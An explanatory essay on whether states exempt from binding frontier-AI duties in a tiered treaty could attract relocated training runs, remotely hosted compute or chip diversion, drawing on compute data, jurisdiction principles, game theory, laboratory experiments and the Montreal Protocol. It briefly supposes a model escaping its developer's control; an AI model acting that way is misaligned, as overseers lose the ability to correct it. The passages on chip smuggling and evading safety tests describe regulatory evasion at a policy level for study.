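# Could states exempt from binding AI duties become havens for frontier training, compute hosting or chip diversion?

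## Voice without duties: the problem and three ways it could arise

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the very large training runs that produce them. Only a few states could host such a run today, but the risks (help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over the systems) would cross every border. Some proposals for international control therefore give every state a seat and a vote, but put binding duties only on the states that have frontier developers. This is a form of tiered agreement, in which all members take part in discussion but different groups carry different duties. An exempt state is a member that has a voice in the agreement but no binding duties on frontier AI. Such a state could become a haven, a place that draws a regulated activity because its rules or enforcement are weaker, whether or not its government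 intends this.

### Why so few states can train a frontier model

Developers train a model by passing enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. The calculations run on specialised chips in data centres, and the processing power these supply is usually called "compute". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more compute in the initial training still makes models better. Developers keep buying more of it, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

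The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so developers put them on one site with very fast connections. Amazon and Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle, for a time the largest known, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s (a chip that analysts use as a unit), a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of about $35 billion. Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee held it.

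Most governments could not pay for such a site, and those that could would still need the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Customs and production records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* indicate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. A census of public cloud regions reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found AI chips in 33 countries and training infrastructure in 24 of them, though a country can have some training chips and still have far too few for a frontier run.

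This situation could change faster than a treaty can. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a planned gigawatt-scale site with a 12-month schedule and a frontier facility that took about four months. A state with nothing worth regulating when the treaty is signed might have a frontier data centre before the members' second meeting. Frontier training also might not need one big site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes training methods that compress the data chips send one another, so that in theory a large run could work over links of less than 100 megabits per second, compared with more than 400 gigabits per second in modern data centres. If that holds at frontier scale, a developer could spread a run over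 several modest sites in several countries.

### A tiered agreement in miniature

In a hypothetical case, one hundred states join an agreement on frontier AI. Five of them, including Arden, have developers that can train frontier models, and these five accept binding duties. Their developers must notify an inspectorate before any training run above a set amount of compute, submit the trained model to outside tests, and hold back its release if it fails. The other ninety-five, including Belmar, accept none of these duties, but they sit in the same assembly, vote on the testing standards and the budget, and receive accident reports. Corvia, a neighbour of Belmar, never joined.

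Exempting Belmar is appealing because it has no frontier developer, so a duty to inspect one would require it to set up an agency that achieved nothing. Giving it a seat, however, would address a real grievance. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports a United Nations advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives.

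Belmar and Corvia differ in law, though they may seem much the same to a developer looking for a lenient site. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so the members can only persuade Corvia, or press it with trade terms, chip sales or sanctions. Belmar has consented to a purpose, a budget and a procedure for changing the rules. The members can use that procedure to ask it for more, and it could lose its seat. But Belmar also has a vote, and if the assembly decides by majority, ninety-five states that like their exemption can outvote the five that want to narrow it.

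In Finke's model, members have little protection against a state in Corvia's position. The model assumes that the NATO states and China have signed a cap on training compute, while some weaker but not negligible states have not. Finke expects the signatories to press the outsiders to join, but plans for the case where pressure fails and an outsider gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build. The signatories' remaining defence is then to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead, so Finke recommends a withdrawal notice of four months, to match the fastest known build. The recommendation assumes that signatories cannot reliably foresee or prevent such a build-up, though an exempt state could at least promise to report one.

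Two different complaints about Belmar are often confused. The first is free-riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without sharing the burden. Belmar is safer because Arden tests its models, but contributes nothing to the testing. It can free-ride this way for decades without any chip or company moving there, and the members of a tiered agreement have in effect consented to this much. The second is jurisdictional arbitrage, in which someone, usually a firm, places an activity in a state because its rules are weaker. Belmar can therefore become a haven through the decisions of foreign companies while its own government takes no notice.

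Sources disagree about how strongly exempt states would attract firms. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers may move when safety audits become too burdensome, much as merchants once docked a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax, but he names no developer that has done so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a similar warning from OpenAI and rejects it, in part because China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023 and so is not an unregulated alternative. That argument covers only China, and leaves open what a developer would do if it faced heavy duties at home and a well-supplied neighbouring state had none.

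### Three routes

The most direct route is to move the training run. The Arden developer builds or leases a data centre in Belmar, trains the model there and sends it back to Arden as a file. A law that covers only training in Arden does not apply. But the move requires land, electricity, staff and a great many chips in Belmar, and a site on the scale of New Carlisle costs tens of billions of dollars and is visible in satellite images. Unless the capacity already existed in Belmar, notifying an inspectorate and undergoing tests would have to be very expensive for the move to seem worthwhile.

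If it is, the developer does not need to move. A data centre in Belmar can rent compute to foreign users over a network, an arrangement called remote access. The customer may be in Arden or Corvia, and its training run looks like any other customer's work from outside the building, so an inspector would depend on the operator's records. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* recounts a similar case, reported by the Wall Street Journal in June 2025, in which Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models there on American chips that they could not have bought for use at home.

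Chip diversion means moving controlled chips to a user or country not authorised to have them. Belmar needs only a port and some trading companies for this, not a data centre. A company in Belmar orders servers in its own name and sends them on to Corvia, or to an undeclared site inside Arden. This is the best measured of the three routes. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, though the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

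Each route requires a different kind of state. Relocated training needs abundant power and a government that welcomes very large projects, hosting needs an established data-centre industry, and diversion can work through a country that has none of these.

### Four things a duty can attach to

Whether any of these routes gets a developer out of its duties depends on what the duties attach to. They could attach to the place where the computing happens, the company that does it, the chip it runs on, or the market where the product is sold.

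States usually rely on the territorial principle of international law, which lets them regulate conduct on their own soil. The less familiar nationality principle also lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. To assess how far this would reach, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. This figure is rough because investment stands in for compute, the data end in 2024, and the study could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

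A duty can also follow the chip. A government with jurisdiction over the chip's designer or manufacturer can attach conditions on resale, location or users to sales. TSMC's position makes this control strong at the point of sale, but it weakens each time the chips change hands. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar division by Hawkins and colleagues, based on the location of the data centre, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. Their division concerns control over compute, so it omits the market, which matters a great deal for a law about AI products. The European Union's AI Act covers providers in other countries if they intend people in the Union to use the output. The legislators' stated reason, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), was "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's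 AI laws likewise apply according to where the user is, not where the company is registered.

Suppose again that the Arden developer moves its training run to Belmar. If Arden's law covers only training within Arden, the duties no longer apply. If it covers every run by an Arden company, the developer owes the same notice and tests as before. To escape them, it would have to genuinely become a Belmar company, and it would still need chips from suppliers subject to the bound states' laws and, most likely, customers in those states. A haven can therefore exist only where duties depend only on location, or where the legal links through companies, chip suppliers and markets are missing or unenforced.

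That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Richardson and colleagues stress that a state can have a legal claim over a data centre without controlling it, because control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments. Belmar could forbid its operators to open their records to Arden's inspectors. Arden could not use nationality to impose duties on a developer that starts out in Belmar. A market rule may not apply to a model that its developer only uses internally. But meeting the condition is not enough to make a state a haven, since it must also have the power supply, chips or trading companies that the route in question requires.

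### What exists now

No binding global agreement on frontier AI exists as of early December 2026, tiered or otherwise, so no state is yet exempt from one. The universal bodies are places for discussion, where every state has a voice and none takes on binding duties. According to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), all 193 members of the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries. It produced a summary by the co-chairs, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and the next session is due in May 2027.

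International statements became more ambitious in autumn 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders from twenty states and the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both discussed later as places where compute gathers, signed the call, but the United States and China did not. Days later, Singapore's foreign minister floated a UN framework convention on AI safeguards and said that any lasting approach must give all states a meaningful stake (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). The Paris Declaration of 9 November goes furthest in content. Its signatories, nine governments and nine companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to a common framework for evaluating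 frontier models and to sharing information on incidents, but the declaration is a diplomatic statement with no means of enforcement (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

The two states that hold most of the compute have agreed only to narrower measures. At a summit in September they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). That same week the White House science adviser told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) contrasts this remark with China's opposite position. In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57,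 according to Mills. That much opposition is a poor basis for a treaty that needs the consent of the states it would bind.

The European Union, China, California and other jurisdictions have binding AI laws, but Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by developers was still voluntary. Southeast Asia, where data centres are multiplying, has a common guide on AI governance that is only advisory. United States export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and some other destinations, have done the most to determine where compute may go.

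### From export controls to safety duties

Most of the observed evasion is therefore evasion of these export controls. It is only partial evidence about safety duties, in part because the motives differ. A Chinese buyer under the controls cannot lawfully get the best chips at any price, so smuggling is the only way to get them. The Arden developer already has its chips and can keep them by complying. It would weigh the cost and delay of testing against the cost of moving, and the number of smuggled chips is very little help in predicting its choice. For light duties such as notification and testing, the export-control record probably overstates the urge to evade. The record is a closer comparison for a strict cap on training compute or a pause, because either would deny developers something they badly want.

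The United States also imposed its export controls on its own, and China has no interest in helping to enforce them. Under a safety agreement that bound China, however, the Chinese government would have a duty to stop chips from being diverted there. Enforcement may still not be stronger overall, because the United States treats chip smuggling as a national security issue and might put less effort into pursuing one of its own companies for breaking testing rules.

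The evidence is also thinnest on the question that matters most for a safety agreement, which is whether companies would move their computing abroad to avoid safety tests. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates cover hardware that physically entered China. They exclude Chinese customers' use of chips in other countries, which is generally permitted under current US controls, as Epoch AI notes, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. This lawful hosting shows that remote access works in practice, but not how many customers would use it to avoid a safety test. The US controls restrict who may have chips but don't require American developers to run tests, so they can't provide an example of a developer moving a training run abroad to avoid such a requirement.

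The practical side of diversion does carry over: whether middlemen in a third country can obtain and forward chips in large numbers despite the penalties, how long the authorities take to notice, and which records reveal the trade. These depend on freight, paperwork and inspection, and would be much the same whatever rule the buyer was trying to escape.

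## What models and laboratory games predict

Economists studying pollution treaties worked out much of the theory behind Belmar's position. The theory starts with public goods, which are benefits that nobody can withhold from others and that do not shrink as more people enjoy them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Safer models benefit people around the world, but the developer or state that makes them safer pays for the work, which makes free-riding tempting.

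### How large a coalition can hold

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models the problem as a simple game in which each country either does nothing or cooperates, at a cost to itself and a benefit to every country. In one example with five countries, cooperating costs a country 4 and gives each of the five, itself included, a benefit of 3. A country that cooperates alone loses 1, so it would rather do nothing. If all five cooperate, each gains 11, which is 15 in benefits minus the cost of 4.

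No world government can make states act, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing. The usual test is that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, calls this internal and external stability. In Barrett's example with five countries, a coalition of two passes. Each member receives 6, gives up 4 and keeps 2. If one left, the other would be acting alone at a loss and would stop too, leaving both with nothing. Each of the three outsiders receives 6 and gives up nothing. An outsider that joined would raise everyone's benefit to 9 but give up 4, ending with 5, so it stays out. The agreement stops at two members, and the five countries together gain 22 of a possible 55.

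The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit (here 4/3, which gives two). It doesn't rise with the number of countries in the world. If the cost were 149 and the benefit 1, a coalition of 150 countries would be stable, but each would end up only 1 better off. Barrett concludes that an agreement can keep nearly every country in only when there is little to gain from it, and that membership is smallest where cooperation would be worth most.

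This is less discouraging for a tiered agreement, which places the main burden on only five of its hundred members. Such an agreement relies on what Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call a privileged group, meaning actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever the others do. Arden and the other four would still have to pass the first half of the test. In Barrett's example, the two members stay because each knows that its exit would end the agreement. Arden would have the same reason to stay only if it expected the other four to abandon the agreement if it left. The United States and China, which hold most of the world's compute, probably each expect that the other would leave if they did, but a smaller state with one frontier developer may not be able to expect this of the other members.

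The basic game also leaves out havens. Barrett's outsiders free-ride, doing nothing whether or not the members act, so restraint by the members never causes more of the harmful activity elsewhere. Barrett does mention relocation in discussing the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, whose members had to keep production from moving to countries outside it. Osmani and Tol point out that the standard theory cannot explain why the protocol has so many members. Barrett attributes this to its restrictions on trade with non-parties, which make staying out expensive. The prediction of small coalitions therefore applies to agreements that lack such leverage over outsiders.

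### When one careless project is enough

The harm a haven does depends on how the dangers from separate projects combine. AI Impacts (2016) sorts global public goods by whose effort decides the result. Defence against a large asteroid needs only one capable country, while clean air depends on everyone's total effort. Other goods depend on the weakest link, as with a dyke around an island, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch.

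The table below shows this for twenty frontier projects, using invented figures. In the first two rows, a careless project does 10 units of harm and a careful one does 1. In the last two rows, a careful project is perfectly safe, while each careless one has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| How the danger adds up (illustrative) | All 20 careless | One careless, in a haven | All 20 careful | Share of the rule's benefit that survives the haven |
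|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: total harm is the sum | 200 | 29 | 20 | 95% |
| Weakest link: total harm is that of the worst project | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| Each careless project has a 10% chance of catastrophe | 88% | 10% | 0% | 89% |
| Each careless project has a 90% chance of catastrophe | almost 100% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

If harm is additive, the members could tolerate a small haven and put their effort elsewhere, but if it is weakest-link, one relocated project undoes the benefit of the other nineteen's precautions. The last two rows suggest that the difference between additive and weakest-link harm is a matter of degree. When any single project could cause a catastrophe but each is unlikely to, the risk is still close to additive. It becomes a weakest-link risk only as one careless project becomes nearly certain to cause the catastrophe.

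Which row fits AI depends on unsettled facts. Fraud, biased decisions and faulty code grow with use, and courts, police and customers can usually cope with one more careless product, so the additive row describes these harms fairly well. The weakest-link row fits if a single model could either show thousands of people how to make a pathogen or escape its developer's control, and nobody could contain the damage. It fits less well if the careful developers' models could defend against the careless one. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that software and data are easy to copy, share and steal, so a model trained in Belmar would not have to stay there. Some safety work fits neither row. If one laboratory publishes a better way to inspect a model, every developer can use it, whether or not a haven exists.

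Emery-Xu and colleagues also separate accidents and misuse from structural risks, which come from the incentives a technology creates. Belmar could add to structural risks without hosting anything. A developer in Arden could point to Belmar when asking for lighter tests, and if Arden agreed, the damage would occur in Arden.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race that is close to the weakest-link case, except that the risk depends only on the leader's capability. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. In this model, a careless developer in Belmar that was well behind the frontier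 would add no risk, so a haven would matter only if it could host a training run at the frontier.

Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone), and the firms can keep to a safe pace without government intervention, because each would lose its own future profits in a disaster. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A developer that believed the risk was high would therefore have little reason to avoid the tests. Developers that think the risk is low, or that expect a rival to race anyway, would have more reason to avoid them.

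Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose newest capabilities stay hidden until they are deployed. The longer this lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break away. A data centre in an exempt state with no reporting duty would lengthen the lag. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly assesses the stability of an agreement between two states by how much the first to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. On that measure, even if the members ask nothing else of Belmar, they have good reason to ask it to report large training runs.

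### When a developer would move

The players in these models are countries or rival firms. A haven also depends on a contest between a government and the firms it regulates, which Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe as a sequence of moves in *AI regulation* (2025). A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that finds the result too costly can still leave the market.

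Such a game is solved backwards, starting with the last move. Suppose Arden requires tests, and its developer trains in Belmar instead. Arden can now pursue the developer through its nationality, its chip supply or its sales, but that takes investigators, may start a quarrel with Belmar, and could damage one of Arden's most valuable companies. If the developer expects these drawbacks to deter Arden, it only has to compare the cost of the tests with the cost of moving. If it expects Arden to act, it must add the likely penalty to the cost of moving. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect companies to comply where evasion costs more than obeying, or where they fear that the government will escalate later. They expect partial evasion where governments lack the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes, especially if closing them requires cooperation across borders.

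The developer's side of this can be written as a condition. It moves if

compliance cost + delay cost > moving cost + (probability of a penalty × size of the penalty).

In an illustrative case, the tests cost $100 million, and waiting for the results costs the developer $300 million in lost sales. Moving the run to Belmar costs $150 million, and the penalty, losing Arden's market or new chips, would cost $10 billion. Staying therefore costs $400 million, while moving costs $150 million plus the expected penalty. The developer gains from moving only if the expected penalty is below $250 million, so it moves if it thinks the chance of a penalty is below 2.5% ($250 million divided by $10 billion).

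| Case (all figures illustrative) | Cost of staying | Cost of moving before any penalty | Penalty | Developer moves if it thinks the chance of a penalty is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $400 million | $150 million | $10 billion | 2.5% |
| Faster tests: delay costs only $30 million | $130 million | $150 million | $10 billion | never moves |
| It already rents suitable compute in Belmar | $400 million | $20 million | $10 billion | 3.8% |
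| Arden can only impose a fine | $400 million | $150 million | $500 million | 50% |
| Arden imposes a long pause that costs $6 billion | $6.1 billion | $150 million | $10 billion | 59.5% |

The delay matters more than the testing fee. If Arden's inspectors worked ten times faster, the developer would stay in Arden even without a penalty. The size of the penalty matters as much as the delay, and an ordinary fine would do little unless the developer thought it would more likely than not have to pay. A long pause is the hardest rule to protect, because the developer would accept a better-than-even chance of losing $10 billion to avoid it.

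The probability in the condition is the chance that Arden finds out multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If inspectors detect half of all moves and Arden punishes one in ten of those, the probability is 5%, enough to deter the developer in the starting case. If Arden punishes only one in twenty-five, it falls to 2% and the developer leaves. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that companies that rent out compute could make detection much easier, because their billing records and basic technical data probably show whether a customer is training a very large model and how much compute it has used. Operators in Belmar would have such records but no duty to show them to anyone.

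The arithmetic simplifies a real decision. It treats a 2.5% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a sure loss of $250 million, but a company that the larger loss could ruin would avoid the risk even at much lower odds. The moving cost of $150 million might cover leased capacity, but it falls far short of the cost of a site like the $35 billion one at New Carlisle. Moving could also save money if Belmar offered cheap power or a subsidy. Finally, Arden's threat has to be believable, and cutting off a leading developer would hurt Arden's own customers and investors.

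### The claim that rules drive AI abroad

Industry groups often say that regulation will make companies leave. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the trade association ACT, warns that if the United States copies European competition rules, capital and talent "will migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions". That warning is about market power rather than safety tests, but companies make the same argument about both. People who favour oversight also worry about this. Heim and colleagues write that the success of their scheme for compute providers depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise migrate to places with weaker oversight. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider national standards less workable where states compete to attract or keep the technology.

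In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri replies that the claim gets the economics wrong because clear rules reduce uncertainty, companies report that good governance procedures speed up their development, and investment flows towards regulated markets. Abiri also cites Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato's review of research on environmental regulation, which found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

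The environmental record is the strongest part of this reply because it rests on many measured cases. It also fits the relocation condition, since few firms move when a rule costs them little compared with moving. But a small average effect does not rule out a move by one company, and one is enough for a weakest-link risk. Environmental rules also mostly raise production costs, while a pre-release test can delay a product in a market where months matter. The evidence about investment is further weakened because regulated markets such as the European Union are also large and rich, so investors might go there despite the rules.

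Abiri's other main argument is that a lead in AI does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country gains very little by giving up safety rules for speed. This is persuasive as advice to governments, but a developer could draw the opposite lesson. If rivals can catch up within months, the developer could lose its lead during a three-month test, and the delay term in the condition becomes very large. A government that wanted to keep its developers would do better to test quickly than to promise that the rules are good for business.

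The destination may not be a small state like Belmar either. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that the United States may have invited companies to shift operations there from stricter countries when it cancelled several federal AI safety measures in January 2025. They also say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, which then failed to enforce the European Union's data protection law against them. If so, a state can be a haven even when it is fully bound by the rules, and exempting Belmar would be only one of several possible gaps in a tiered agreement.

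### Measuring what leaks

The usual measure of leakage is the rise in an activity in exempt places divided by its fall in places bound by the rule. Suppose that before an agreement caps training compute, the five bound states use 100 units a year for frontier training and the exempt states use 10. A year later, the bound states use 80 and the exempt states 15. The rise of 5 divided by the fall of 20 gives a leakage rate of 25%. The cap still cut the world total from 110 to 95, but growth in the exempt states offset a quarter of the bound states' reduction. A rate above 100% would mean that the rule had increased the total.

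A before-and-after comparison can mislead badly for AI, because leakage should be measured against what would have happened without the rule. Suppose that under a cap, compute falls from 100 units to 80 in bound states and rises from 10 to 15 in exempt states. The before-and-after leakage rate is 25%, because the exempt states gained 5 units while the bound states lost 20. If the exempt states would have grown to 13 units anyway, the cap caused a rise of only 2, and the rate is 10%. If the bound states would also have grown to 120, the cap removed 40 units there, and the rate drops to 5%. Frontier training compute is growing roughly fivefold a year, so the result would depend mostly on the estimate of growth without the rule. Researchers have measured leakage from climate and tax rules, where growth is slower and the records go back further.

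The leakage rate also suits a cap better than a testing duty, which may not prevent any training run. Suppose that nineteen of twenty developers take the tests at home and one moves to Belmar. The bound states have lost one run and Belmar has gained one, so the leakage rate is 100%, though 95% of the runs are still under the rule. The share of frontier runs that escape the tests is therefore more useful to the members than the leakage rate. For a weakest-link risk, they would also need to know how capable the models from those few runs are and how careless their developers are.

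### What a vote adds

Belmar also has a vote, which no outsider in Barrett's game has. A state that helped draft a short list of duties may find it easier to accept them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested a similar idea in the laboratory in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. Few players joined coalitions that demanded a lot of their members. When all players had to negotiate a minimum contribution that even the least willing would accept, they often came close to the best result for the group. This is an argument for minimal duties that apply to all states, including those exempt from the main ones.

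It works only if the least willing player wants something above zero. A state that earns money by hosting untested training runs may want no duty at all, and can vote for that. The ninety-five exempt states have enough votes to keep their exemption under majority voting, and Belmar alone could block a change if unanimity were required. However, most of the ninety-five would have no data centres to protect and would share the danger from a careless training run in Belmar, so they might well vote for a reporting duty that placed no burden on them. The members would do well to agree on the voting rule, and the conditions for ending an exemption, before any exempt state has an industry to defend.

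The bound states could also tie the duties to something Belmar wants, such as chips or access to their markets. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) examines whether such a link can work when each country can refuse to contribute. In its theory, linking helps only if a country gains more from open trade with all the others than it saves by free-riding. Even then, each country does best to join if enough others contribute and to stay out if too few do. The tipping point between the two is always more than half of the others when countries can answer tariffs with tariffs of their own, which makes the link risky.

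An exempt state without chip factories or a large market has few ways to retaliate against a chip embargo, so the bound states may have an easier task than countries in a tariff war. A state with oil, minerals or a lot of capital to invest is in a stronger position.

### Six hundred students and two cards

Barrett and Dannenberg then tested the game on 600 undergraduates at two German universities. The students played 25 rounds in groups of five, with 20 groups in each version. In every round, each player handed in either a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to keep out. The instructions did not mention trade, climate or countries.

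In the unlinked game, players got the benefits of trade whether or not they contributed. With low gains from trade, each player earned 14 tokens if all five contributed and 9 if nobody did, but a player who was the only one to hold back earned 17. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other. A player who held back while the other four contributed now earned 13 tokens instead of 17, which made contributing the better choice. If only three of the others contributed, a player did better by holding back, earning 12 tokens rather than 11. With higher gains from trade, contributing was the better choice once three others contributed.

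All groups began with five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted before each further set of five rounds on whether to link. In the "unilateral" version, a single vote put the whole group into the linked game, and nobody had to contribute. In the "multilateral" version, the link needed three votes out of five when the gains from trade were high and four when they were low. If it passed, those who had voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds. Those who had voted against it could choose whether to contribute, but would face the tariffs if they didn't. Their position is much like that of an exempt state whose chip supply depends on its conduct.

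| Version | Groups playing the linked game after the first vote | Contributions in those groups | Groups playing the linked game after the last vote | Contributions in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low gains, unilateral | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Low gains, multilateral | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| High gains, unilateral | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| High gains, multilateral | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |

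Groups tried the link sooner when one player could impose it, but with low gains from trade they failed to coordinate about half the time. In 15 of 18 cases of failure, the group either kept failing or gave up the link. When a majority had to agree, groups were slower to adopt the link, but nearly everyone contributed once they did. This was partly because the rules required players who voted yes to contribute. Those who voted no mostly contributed too, because the tariffs then made it worthwhile. With low gains from trade, groups that ended in the unlinked game had contribution rates of only 18% to 25% in the last rounds.

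Commitment seems to have mattered more than the vote. In an extra version of the game, Barrett and Dannenberg required a majority but let its members hold back afterwards. This did no better than letting one player impose the link. The published article, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (2022), also finds that success requires a majority to agree and to commit. This favours including a clause in a tiered agreement that starts a chip embargo only after a set number of supplier states have bound themselves to it, because one supplier acting alone could fail and make a later attempt harder.

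When the players voted on the link with low gains, two out of five could stop it. A quarter of the groups were still without it at the end, although in theory a yes vote could not leave a player worse off. Barrett and Dannenberg connect this with expectations, since players who never played the linked game did not expect the others to behave differently in it. These players blocked a rule that would have paid them, even though they had no exemption to protect. A state with real income from lax rules would have a stronger reason to block one.

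### From students to states

Whether such results apply to governments is disputed. *Preventing Deterioration in International Cooperation For Global Justice* argues that they plausibly do, and predicts from experiments of this kind that cooperation between states on a global public good will tend to decay over time. One reason for caution is that the stakes were small. A token was worth four cents, so when everyone else kept the agreement, a student who also kept it earned only four cents a round more than one who broke it if the gains from trade were low, and 36 cents more if they were high. Another reason is that the five players were anonymous and equal, and each could see exactly what the others had done, whereas states differ enormously in power and often cannot see what happens in one another's data centres.

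Students also make their own decisions, while a government answers to ministries, companies and voters who want different things. Finus notes that almost all models of these treaties also treat a country as a single planner acting for its people's welfare, and that models of membership assume countries comply once they have joined. Both assumptions are doubtful for a possible haven. Belmar's energy ministry might welcome a data centre that its foreign ministry had promised to report, and the country's inspectors might never visit the site.

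The experiments do apply to one part of the problem, namely whether states would accept minimal duties in return for chips and market access, and which voting rule would help. They do not cover companies that avoid safety tests. A player who handed in a black card saved the cost of contributing, but could not earn anything by hosting an activity that another player had restricted. Barrett and Dannenberg's model also leaves out such shifts of activity between countries. They expect that including them would weaken countries' incentive to cooperate without a link to trade, and strengthen their incentive to create that link.

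## What happened when other treaties exempted or missed some states

The treaties on ozone, climate, shipping and tax bind some states later or less strictly than others, and don't bind some states at all. For decades, chemical makers, steel companies, shipowners and multinational groups have been able to move business to places with lighter rules, which Barrett and Dannenberg's students could not do.

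### The Montreal Protocol: late deadlines and closed markets

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Article 5 gave developing countries with low consumption extra time. Industrial countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and Article 5 countries had to stop by 2010, with money from richer members to help pay for the change. Article 5 countries were never exempt in the way that Belmar is, because they had a deadline and had to report their production every year until then.

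The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out a separate clause on trade with states that have not joined. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from these states starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs from non-members, discourage exports of CFC production technology to them, and give no new subsidies, credits or guarantees for equipment that would help them produce CFCs. A company that moved its CFC plant to a non-member would have lost its customers in every member state, and might have struggled to equip the plant.

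An earlier wording, also published by the Ozone Secretariat, barred only Article 5 countries from exporting controlled chemicals to non-parties, starting in 1993. This closed the route by which a lightly bound member could supply an outsider, as Belmar would if it sent chips on to Corvia.

The trade bans in Article 4 do not depend only on whether a state has joined the protocol. A non-party can be exempted if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the controls and has submitted data to show it. A state that has joined still counts as a non-party for trade in a particular chemical if it has not agreed to be bound by the controls on that chemical. If a tiered AI agreement copied this rule for chips, Belmar would keep its seat and vote, but chip suppliers would have to treat it like Corvia until it accepted some control on frontier training.

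Nobody can say how much CFC production the trade bans kept from moving to countries outside the treaty, because every member of the United Nations eventually joined, leaving almost no outsiders for comparison. Affordable substitutes and financial help for developing countries also made joining easier, so Barrett probably gives the bans too much credit.

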